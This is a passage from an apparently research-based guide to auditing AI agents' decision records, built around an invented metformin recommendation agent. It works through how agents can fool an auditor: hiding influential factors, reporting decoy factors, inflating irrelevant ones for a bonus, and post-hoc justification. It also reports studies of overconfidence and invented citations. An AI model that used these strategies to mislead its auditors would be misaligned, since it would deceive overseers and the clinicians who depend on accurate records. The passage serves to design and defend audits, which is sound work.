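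An agent can also gain by hiding only some factors. Suppose changing the formulary rule always changes the metformin recommendation, while changing the nurse's note changes the recommendation half the time. A truthful report loses 0.028 on average, but a report that names only the rule loses nothing, because the auditor's single test always falls on the rule and always confirms it. An agent under this pressure would keep its clear-cut reasons in the record and drop the marginal ones.

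The auditor could respond by testing a random factor whenever a report is empty, but an agent could get around this with a decoy. Suppose it reports 0.01 for the patient's preferred appointment time, which has no influence, and 0 for everything else. The auditor then tests only the appointment time and finds no influence, and the agent loses 0.0001.

### Why a bonus for completeness leads to invented factors

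Rewarding an agent for each factor it reports can discourage omissions, but it can also lead the agent to report factors that had no influence, which Zhang and colleagues call inflation. In the version they analyse, the agent earns a bonus whenever the auditor tests a factor it reported, whatever the test finds. If the factor had no influence, the agent gains the bonus minus p² per test, where p is the number it reported. With a bonus of 0.25, an agent that reports the patient's age at 0.3 loses 0.09 when the reruns show that age made no difference, for a net gain of 0.16. Reporting any number between 0 and 0.5 would score better than leaving age out.

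If the auditor gave a bonus only after finding that a reported factor had influenced the decision, the model would gain nothing by reporting irrelevant ones. The mistake of rewarding mentions without checking that they are selective also occurs in tests of faithfulness. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examine an existing test that inserts a word into a question and penalises an explanation only if the word changed the answer and the explanation omits it. They prove that a model can get full marks without revealing anything about what influenced it, for example by repeating the entire question. They propose instead measuring the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the question earns no credit on that measure, because the explanation then mentions influential and irrelevant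 words equally often.

### A floor of random tests

The auditor can correct this by reserving a fixed share of the tests for factors chosen without regard to the agent's report and using the rest on whatever the agent says mattered. The total number of tests stays the same, but the agent can no longer reduce a factor's chance of being tested to zero by leaving it out of the report.

The noisier the tests are, the larger the floor must be. In the two-factor example, a 10% floor is too small, because silence would still score higher (−0.033) than truth (−0.083). Zhang and colleagues' formula puts the break-even floor at 25% with three reruns per test and about 9% with ten. In their own data, a 10% floor made truth score better than silence on almost every question, probably because many factors there either always or never changed the answer.

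Their theorem compares truthful reporting only with complete silence. When some factors are noisier than others, an agent can still gain slightly by understating a noisy one, because this shifts tests towards the other factors. In the researchers' simulations, truthful reporting did better than a range of distorted reports once the floor reached 10%.

Audits that respond to reports can sometimes work. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, consider students who grade each other's work while an instructor checks some of the grades. If all the grades for a submission are very high, the instructor may suspect dishonesty and want to check such submissions more often. They acknowledge that this gives students new ways to manipulate the system, but they design a rule that keeps honest grading each student's best strategy and requires less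 checking than a fixed probability would. A hospital could similarly check records more often when they list suspiciously few factors, though it would have to work out the incentives for its own case.

The random tests also need a list to draw from. In the verification game, the auditor fixes the list of factors in advance, but in a decision record the agent writes the list, so a nurse's note that the agent leaves out can't be selected for testing. The hospital would have to build its own list, for instance from the contents of the chart or from the documents that the execution log shows the agent opened.

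### A simulated agent, a menu and repeated rounds

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, all from 2026, on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. GSM8K has maths word problems, HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, and BBQ tests for social bias. Each model answered the questions and rated the listed factors, and the researchers then tried three replacements for each factor. The study used about 70,000 model calls in total.

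Suppression would hide factors that affect a model's answer, as one BBQ question shows. Helen and John both interview for an engineering post, Helen does badly on the maths and John does well, and the model is asked who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John. Its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' identities, their qualifications or the framing of the question. It had rated both identity and qualifications at 0, so proportional auditing would never have tested either.

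The strongest support for the theory comes from a simulated agent rather than a language model. The agent was a program that searched for the highest-scoring report, given the influences measured on the real questions.

| Audit rule | Factors suppressed | Factors inflated | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
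| Independent of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A 10% floor restored truthful reporting for about 98% of factors, and two other scoring formulas gave the same pattern. The 63.1% rate of truthful reporting under proportional auditing probably overstates the agent's honesty. Exactly the same share of factors was inflated once there was a bonus, which suggests that the truthfully reported factors were those with no influence. If so, the agent hid every factor that mattered and truthfully reported 0 for the rest. These results confirm the algebra on realistic numbers but provide no evidence about how language models behave.

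In the second test, the real models chose from a menu of possible reports, including telling the truth, staying silent and inflating everything. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose silence under proportional auditing and truth under independent auditing. This is a weak test of strategy, because the prompt told them to pick the highest number shown. When the researchers described the audit rule but not the rewards, the models adapted much less.

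The third test ran over several rounds. After each round, the models saw their score and the effects that the audit had found, and were told to maximise their total. Proportional auditing led to more suppression and less accurate reports than independent auditing. The difference was clearer over 20 rounds for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, not proof that the models had found the best strategy.

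The scores need careful interpretation. On HotpotQA the models averaged 0.783 on a version of the score where 1 is perfect, but a report that gave every paragraph zero influence would score 0.8 if only two of a question's ten paragraphs mattered and both were decisive. Some measured influences may also be artefacts of the method. In one case DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that the text did not provide the information, and its answer was counted as changed whichever of the ten paragraphs the researchers altered. They compared answers by exact wording and used a shorter prompt for the reruns, so a rephrased refusal could count as a change.

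Randomness in the agent would make this worse. The researchers used settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The invented metformin agent recommended stopping in only 14 of 20 runs on an unchanged chart. If its recorded decision is "stop", about 30% of reruns would produce a different decision even if the auditor replaced only an irrelevant factor, so that factor would appear to have an influence of 0.3. An auditor would need to subtract the rate at which decisions change on unaltered charts before scoring the agent's report.

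### When the incentive would reach a deployed agent

These experiments give little reason to think that today's agents work out an audit rule and hide factors to escape it. The models followed the incentive when they were told the payoffs, and less reliably otherwise. A medication agent that no one rewards for its records has no audit score to maximise. The audit rule becomes important if developers train agents on the results of such tests, or if buyers use those results to choose between agents.

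In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to reveal in their reasoning what influenced their answers. They inserted cues, such as a user's opinion, into questions and rewarded reasoning from which a second model could predict what the first would have answered without the cue. On one set of logic questions, the second model could detect 12% of influential cues from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test in the prompt also helped another model, Qwen3-235B, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points on a measure combining detection and false alarms.

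The results also depended on what was tested. Training improved the reporting of cues that favoured an answer, raising the combined measure from 34% to 72% for Qwen3-235B. A similar experiment with cues that argued against an answer raised it only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on more general changes to a question. A developer who rewards an agent for disclosing a user's suggestions therefore can't assume that it will also disclose a note warning against a drug. All of these gains were in reasoning traces, not in records written for an auditor.

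In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or hint when it had changed their decision and for omitting it when it had not. The training data had to contain equal numbers of each case, because if only one insertion in ten had changed the decision, a model could have earned the reward 90% of the time by never mentioning any. For inserted words, the correlation between influencing the decision and being mentioned rose from near zero to 0.54 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

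Even with balanced data, the explanations became shorter, especially when the model appeared to detect no influence. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as caution about mentioning something that might not matter, and warn that shorter explanations can leave out context that human overseers need. They also measured influence on the models' decisions before training and didn't update those measurements, so part of the improvement may come from decisions that shifted to fit the old measurements.

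Their work also bears on the verification game's assumption that the agent knows what influences it. When they trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed a decision, the models learned to do so but still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations. Rewarding disclosure can help a model like that, but it can do less for a model that can't identify what influenced it, and training can make such a model more misleading. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, and both learned to give confident, specific accounts of what would have changed their output. These accounts were often wrong, and reading them improved the predictions of weaker models but worsened those of stronger ones.

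Another way to discourage silence is to refuse decisions that come without checkable claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, simulated a trader that proposes deals to a risk manager, with GPT-4.1 in both roles. The trader could attach claims about its intent and its risk limits, and the manager checked some at random. The manager rejected borderline proposals that came without claims, so approvals of these deals fell sharply when the trader could send only the proposal and recovered when it could attach claims.

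The simulation's design partly caused the collapse, since its rules didn't allow silence and the borderline deals were all within the limits. The simulation also generated the trader's true intent, so the manager could check a claim about intent against it, whereas a hospital has nothing to check such a claim against. Rejecting records with empty fields would also encourage made-up alternatives.

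Choosing between agents could create the same pressure without any training on records. Suppose a hospital tries out five medication agents, tests only the factors they report, and keeps the one with the fewest failed tests. The hospital will tend to favour an agent whose records omit the less certain influences, even if none of the five has any information about the audits. If the hospital drew some of the tested factors at random from the charts, those omissions would count against the agent.

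## Repeated runs as a test of recorded alternatives and confidence

The metformin experiment used 20 runs on the unchanged chart only as a baseline for the runs on altered charts. An auditor can also use those 20 runs to test two fields that can't be checked against logs, the rejected alternatives and the confidence figure. To do this, the auditor needs to know what the agent recommended in each run, not just how often it recommended stopping.

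### Twenty runs on one chart

The invented agent recommended stopping metformin in 14 of the 20 runs, halving the dose in five, and keeping the drug and repeating the test in one. In the original record, it had recommended stopping the drug, with a confidence of 0.9.

| Recommendation | Place in the original record | Runs | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop metformin | Chosen | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
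| Halve the dose | Rejected alternative | 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% |
| Keep the drug and repeat the test | Rejected alternative | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |

The repeated runs support the recorded list of alternatives, because the agent chose each of the two listed options in some runs and never chose an unlisted one. The recorded confidence of 90% is less well supported, because it lies outside the interval for "stop". If the agent's true rate of recommending "stop" were 90%, a set of 20 runs would contain 14 or fewer such recommendations only about 1% of the time.

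The gap between 0.9 and 0.7 concerns how often the agent reaches the same recommendation from the same chart. It doesn't show whether stopping is correct. The other six runs are wrong if the formulary requires stopping, but the 14 runs that agree could all be wrong if the eGFR of 28 belongs to another patient. And if the 0.9 referred only to the eGFR being below 30, the varying recommendations wouldn't contradict it.

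The auditor should also check the confidence figures in the reruns. Suppose all 20 records give a confidence of 0.9, whichever option they recommend. If only one option can be right for this patient, at most 14 of the 20 recommendations are right, so the agent's stated confidence is 90% but its accuracy is at most 70%. The auditor can conclude this without knowing which option is right. This does not hold if a doctor would accept either stopping or halving.

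### Missing options and options that never occur

In a different set of invented results, the agent still recommends stopping the drug in 14 runs and keeping it in one, but in the other five it refers the patient to a kidney specialist. The record therefore omits an option that the agent chooses about a quarter of the time, and lists one, halving the dose, that it never chose.

The omission is the more serious finding because a doctor who reads the record would want to know that the same agent, given the same chart, often asks for a specialist. But the reruns don't prove that the agent considered a referral in the run that produced the record. It may settle on one option early in each run without weighing any others.

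The absence of "halve the dose" is weaker evidence. With no occurrences in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. An option that the agent chooses in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20, and the auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even with more runs, an option won't appear if the agent seriously considers it but rejects it every time, as it might under a strict formulary rule. Changing the chart until halving the dose becomes the sensible choice would help, since an agent that still never halves it probably doesn't treat halving as an option.

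Someone also has to sort free-text recommendations into options. "Reduce to one tablet a day" could count as halving the dose or as something else, so the auditor should decide what counts as each option before reading the runs.

No published study appears to have compared the alternatives in agents' records with the options that turn up in reruns. The nearest work is *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, in which Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how often a given feature would appear in their own output, then sampled the output to check. When the task was to write a short function that measures how deeply parentheses are nested, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, because it expected to use the one that finds a maximum. Only one of five samples called any of them. The model had mentioned the alternative,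 writing the comparison out in code, but had treated it as rare.

Zeng and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't indicate how often models make such mistakes. It also has only five samples, although the 95% interval of 4% to 62% excludes the model's figure. The example shows that a model can name a real alternative and still badly misjudge how likely it is to choose that alternative. An auditor could ask a medication agent how often in 20 runs it would recommend each option, and then run it 20 times.

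The record format that Vispute and Kadam propose includes a pointer from each rejected alternative to the step that ruled it out, so the auditor knows which log entry to check. A matching entry is only weak evidence of what the agent had in mind, as it is for the stated intents in their format.

*Brain API* (2026) describes a control system for agents. The system selects the highest-ranked candidate that passes its policies. The record contains the other candidates and why the system rejected each, so an auditor can repeat the selection from the record alone. This works because the system, unlike a language model, chooses from an explicit ranked list.

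### Calibration and how to measure it

Suppose a pharmacist judges 200 of the invented agent's recommendations, so that the auditor can compare stated confidence with outcomes:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Judged right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The agent would be calibrated if the share right matched the stated confidence in every row. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, ignoring its direction, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

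(100 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.00 + 40 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.12

The measured error depends partly on how the auditor groups the confidence figures. A low error also doesn't mean the figures help anyone find the bad recommendations. The pharmacist judged 136 of the 200 recommendations right, so an agent that wrote 0.68 in every record would have an error of zero, even though its figures would be the same for good and bad recommendations. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

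### Studies of stated confidence

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial software changes. After one agent wrote a fix, another agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
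| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Discrimination was also poor, between 0.51 and 0.58. It was slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, when the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after the reviewer saw the fix, which then failed. If the same happens with decision records, a hospital might learn more from a confidence figure given before the agent starts than from one filled in at the end.

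Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of cases, and the average drop was slightly larger when the fix eventually worked (46 points) than when it didn't (38 points). Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But for GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes about equally, so it made the reviewer more cautious without making it better at spotting failures. A separate reviewer gave the estimates in all these tests, so the results may not apply exactly to agents that rate their own work in a record.

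Models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study used the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. The best two are newer than the models in the coding study, so the type of task may not explain the whole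 difference.

A stated confidence may also measure a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the rating usually predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options predicted correctness better than the rating did. Stated confidence showed a similar pattern in four reasoning models. On this reading, the 0.9 in the metformin record indicates that the agent would stand by its recommendation, not that the recommendation has a 90% chance of being right.

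How a decision record asks for confidence may affect the rating an agent gives. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds one direction in models' internal activity associated with accuracy and another associated with stated confidence. The two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of +0.26, but became opposed, at −0.63, when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Most decision records ask for a decision and a confidence rating together. A hospital could ask for the ratings in a separate step and check whether they become better calibrated.

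Training on outcomes can make an agent's stated confidence much better calibrated. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step the chance that it would complete a simulated household task. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart. A confidence figure in a medication record might likewise reflect how easy similar charts usually are, and not anything that went wrong in this run.

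### Hedging in words

Agents also express uncertainty in words, as when a justification describes kidney damage as "probably" permanent. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether such words match the variation in a model's answers. For each sentence in a response, they sampled further responses to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. Averaging these shares over all of a model's sentences with "probably" gives the level of agreement that the word stands for in that model.

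Within one dataset, these averages predicted the agreement for new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The hedges also differed little from one another, and much of the apparent stability of their ranking across datasets came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these sentences out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An auditor who works out what "probably" means in an agent's medication reviews therefore can't assume that it means the same in its discharge letters.

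*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) proposes training models to hedge to match how much their own sampled answers vary. The method is designed not to change the answers themselves, so a model could learn to hedge faithfully and still be wrong as often as before.

### Reasons that argue for the other option

A study of agent populations shows how a record can lose the evidence that an action and its reason disagreed. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each honest agent also wrote a one-sentence reason, which the others could read in some of the experiments. (The remaining agents were adversaries that always dismissed the alert.)

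According to the paper's appendix, the experiments with visible reasons contained 92,874 honest decisions. In 27.2% of them, the agent's action differed from the one its text had argued for. The software discarded every mismatched reason. For 11.0% of all decisions, it had the model write a new reason to fit the action, and for the other 16.2% it left the reason blank. The new reasons, which Magistrali and Shani call post hoc justifications, made up about 13% of the reasons that the other agents could read. A reader who saw only the final text would have found no contradictions.

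The experiment's software helped create the mismatches, so the 27.2% doesn't measure how often agents misreport their reasons. The software read the probability the model gave each action and drew an action at random from those probabilities, separately from the text. If a model's text favored escalating but the model gave dismissal a 45% probability, the draw would contradict the text almost half the time. The mismatch rate was only 3.3% in the 51,482 decisions with hidden reasons. In an ordinary agent, the action and the reason come from the same text, so the rate could be very different.

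A similar repair step in a decision-record system would still produce post-hoc rationalisation automatically, because the software would prompt the model for a better reason whenever it detected a mismatch. If the system kept the original reason and labelled any replacement, an auditor could see that the two differed.

### Settings, prompts and repeated errors

How much an agent varies depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose a decision comes down to one token with two possible values, and the model picks "stop" with probability p at a temperature of 1. At temperature T the probability becomes:

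p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

An agreement rate of 70% at a temperature of 1 rises to 84% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. An operator could therefore make the agent's agreement rate match a stated confidence of 0.9 by lowering the temperature, without improving its decisions. The effect is harder to predict for real agents, which choose thousands of tokens. Magistrali and Shani found that one of their servers returned identical text whenever they repeated a prompt, even though the model could give the less likely action a probability of more than a third. Rerunning such a system would suggest perfect stability.

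The order of options in a prompt can also change a model's answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reordered the options in 48 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the reorderings for only 56% of the questions. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 35%. An auditor should therefore rerun the case with the hospital's own settings and prompt, then separately report the results of trivial changes to the prompt, such as reordering the options.

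Agents also differ widely in stability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the result changed between runs on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the agent. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents judge three times whether the same data supported a financial prediction. All three conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of cases for the three most consistent models, but in as few as 15% for Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was steadier in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which gave it 50 computer tasks five times each. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in no run on six others.

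As those six tasks illustrate, a model can be consistently wrong, which is the most important objection to using agreement as a sign of correctness. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with each participant collecting 50 answers per question. Agreement had a weak to moderate correlation with correctness, between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but in a smaller check on the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong. Stated confidence was not clearly better than agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini, its correlation with correctness was 0.21, compared with 0.31 for agreement, though with only 50 questions the difference could be chance.

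Even when newer models make few errors, they can repeat them across runs. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models five times on the US law school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, and made the same few mistakes each time.

Rerunning the case on another company's model doesn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the science questions that Ding compared, and they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. If the laboratory had filed another patient's eGFR in the metformin patient's chart, both models might recommend stopping the drug in all 20 runs. The auditor would find that error by tracing the number back to the blood sample.

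## Checking cited evidence against its source

A source check compares the evidence in the metformin record with the laboratory system and the formulary. It consists of six smaller checks on each item, which are best done in order because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything.

| Check | eGFR result of 28 | Formulary rule |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The laboratory system holds such a result for this patient | The formulary has an entry on metformin and kidney function |
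| It is the version the agent read | A stored copy shows the result as it stood when the agent read it | A stored copy shows the text the agent received |
| The agent retrieved it before deciding | The log shows the chart query before the recommendation | The log shows the lookup before the recommendation |
| It contains what the record claims | The number, patient and date match | The limit is 30, and the rule requires stopping rather than a review |
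| It supports the decision | The result reflects the patient's usual kidney function | The rule covers patients like this one |
| The record omits nothing that points the other way | The agent opened no conflicting results or letters | The agent opened no exceptions or conflicting guidance |

### Existence, version and timing

Models that cite sources without searching often invent them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that models generated for neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as brain injury. More than half contained an error, and more than a quarter matched no real publication. GPT invented 27% of its references, and Grok invented 50%. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, journals and page numbers, so a reader could identify them only by searching databases.

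Agents that search the web do much better on this check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions online and write reports with citations. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of the links worked. A dead link doesn't prove that the agent invented the source, because the site may have removed the page or blocked the program that tried to open it.

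A source can also change after the agent reads it. Suppose the laboratory reported an eGFR of 28 at 8:10, the agent read it at 9:00, and the laboratory corrected it to 38 at 11:00. An auditor who saw only the corrected result would wrongly conclude that the agent had misread it. Web pages change and disappear too, as Onweller and colleagues note. The software that runs the agent should therefore store a copy of whatever each tool returned, with a hash to reveal later changes. It should also store the text that reached the model, because software can shorten a long document, and the missing part might contain an exception to the rule.

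The execution log shows whether the agent retrieved the source before it made its recommendation. Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that even accurate citations added this way can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Finding that the agent retrieved the source first is weaker evidence than finding that it didn't, because the agent may have settled on its recommendation in its hidden reasoning before it opened the source.

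### Whether the source contains the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of claims that the judging model found supported ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). At least 80% of the same models' citations led to a page on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at the page would usually have been satisfied.

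More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. They suggest that a model that has read many pages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. All of these models now have successors, but the pattern is a reason for auditors to check long research tasks more closely than short ones.

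Other studies report very different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. The studies used different models, questions and judges, so the difference in rates doesn't show that citations have become worse.

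The error rate also depends on whether one counts individual statements or whole responses. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, but nearly half of responses contained at least one. A hospital that wants to know how many records contain an error needs the rate per response.

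Unsupported claims range from small slips to serious misreporting. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. GPT gave the wrong data for a study in 15 instances and invented 12 studies. Gemini stated a study's end points (the outcomes it measured) correctly in 20 of 23 cases, and GPT did so in 16 of 26. Both models also overstated evidence, for example by describing modest benefits as "practice-changing". Overstatement is harder to catch than a wrong number because the auditor has to judge how strong the evidence is.

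When several agents pass material to one another, the final report can't show where a mistake entered. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples about 200 sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems and checks them at the step where the agent wrote them. An auditor could do the same for a hospital system only if its logs recorded what each agent received and returned.

### Whether the source supports the decision

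An accurately reported source can still fail to justify the decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats justification as a separate question, which depends on factors such as how current the source is and which patients it covers. For example, the formulary rule might apply only to patients with lasting kidney disease, while this patient's eGFR fell because of dehydration. The evidence field would be accurate, but the rule would not justify stopping metformin.

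A decision can also be right when the source doesn't support the reasons given for it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results. For each answer, a search program then found the five most relevant passages in the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer.

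When GPT-5 was tested, its overall conclusions always pointed in the same direction as the human reviewers', but the judge found support for only about 63% of them. Across all the questions, support ranged from 60% to 65%, depending on the model. Agreement with the reviewers is 90% to 98% across the types of bias in the paper's summary, but only about 80% for two of the five types in its detailed results. Even so, checking whether the conclusions were right would not have revealed how many lacked support.

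### What automated judges get wrong

Most of these rates depend on a language model's verdicts, because few researchers can afford to pay experts to read thousands of sources. The model's errors therefore affect these rates. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

Even a judge that good can make a reliable agent look much worse than it is. Suppose the judge is right about 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, and that sources support 95% of an agent's claims. The share that the judge marks as supported is:

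0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.842

About 16% of the claims then appear unsupported, when the true figure is 5%. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

(0.842 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.95

The correction requires separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims, which a single agreement figure doesn't provide.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. The judge also counted any claim it was uncertain about as a failure. The program that extracted the claims assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences may have failed because the program wrongly attributed them to that source.

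In Liang and colleagues' study, showing the judge one passage instead of five greatly reduced the support rate, so some answers were probably marked "unsupported" because the judge wasn't shown the right passage. An answer saying that a trial report omits some detail is also hard to support with a quotation. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, it found less support on most topics and dismissed many more answers as out of scope. The support rate therefore depends on the judge, but the comparison doesn't show which judge was right. GPT-5 was also judging some of its own work.

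A hospital can avoid part of this problem by using an ordinary program to compare the recorded eGFR with the laboratory's number. For claims that need interpretation, a pharmacist could review a random sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample should include claims the judge accepted, because reviewing only the rejected ones would never reveal the errors the judge missed.

### Contrary evidence that the record leaves out

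Omitted contrary evidence is the hardest case to detect. The first five checks start from an item in the record, so they can't find something the agent read but left out. Suppose the agent also opened an eGFR result of 61 from three weeks earlier and a doctor's note that the patient had been vomiting. These suggest that the fall in kidney function may be temporary, which is a reason to repeat the test before stopping the drug for good. A record that cites only the result of 28 and the formulary rule could still pass all five checks, because both items can be genuine, accurate and relevant.

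An auditor can check whether the agent omitted opposing evidence if there is a log of everything it retrieved. The auditor lists all the items the tools returned before the recommendation, then asks someone who hasn't seen the decision record to mark each one as supporting the recommendation, opposing it or neither. Comparing this list with the record's evidence field shows which opposing items the agent left out.

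One omission may only reflect a wish for a short record, so a pattern across many records is more informative. Suppose, in another invented example, that a hospital examines 100 medication records:

| Items the agent retrieved | Number | Cited in the record | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the recommendation | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Opposing the recommendation | 80 | 12 | 15% |

If the agent left items out only to save space, it should have omitted similar shares of the supporting and opposing items. A gap could also arise because the opposing items were less important on average, so the auditor should compare items that the reader rated as equally important. If the gap remains, the records are selective. Finding out whether the omitted items affected the decisions would require rerunning the cases without them.

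The log won't contain evidence the agent never requested. If the agent requested only the latest eGFR, the earlier result of 61 would be in the chart but not in the log. The auditor would have to search the chart too and decide whether a careful clinician would have asked for the earlier results.

*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public AI search and research tools, found that between 54.7% and 94.8% of research agents' answers were one-sided, depending on the agent. A reviewer can't tell from these figures whether an agent found opposing evidence and left it out or its searches returned none. The reviewer would need a retrieval log to see which happened.

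### Correct citations that the model did not use

A citation can pass all six checks even if the model didn't rely on it. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. The last condition fails if a model generates an answer it learned in training and then attaches a document that agrees with it.

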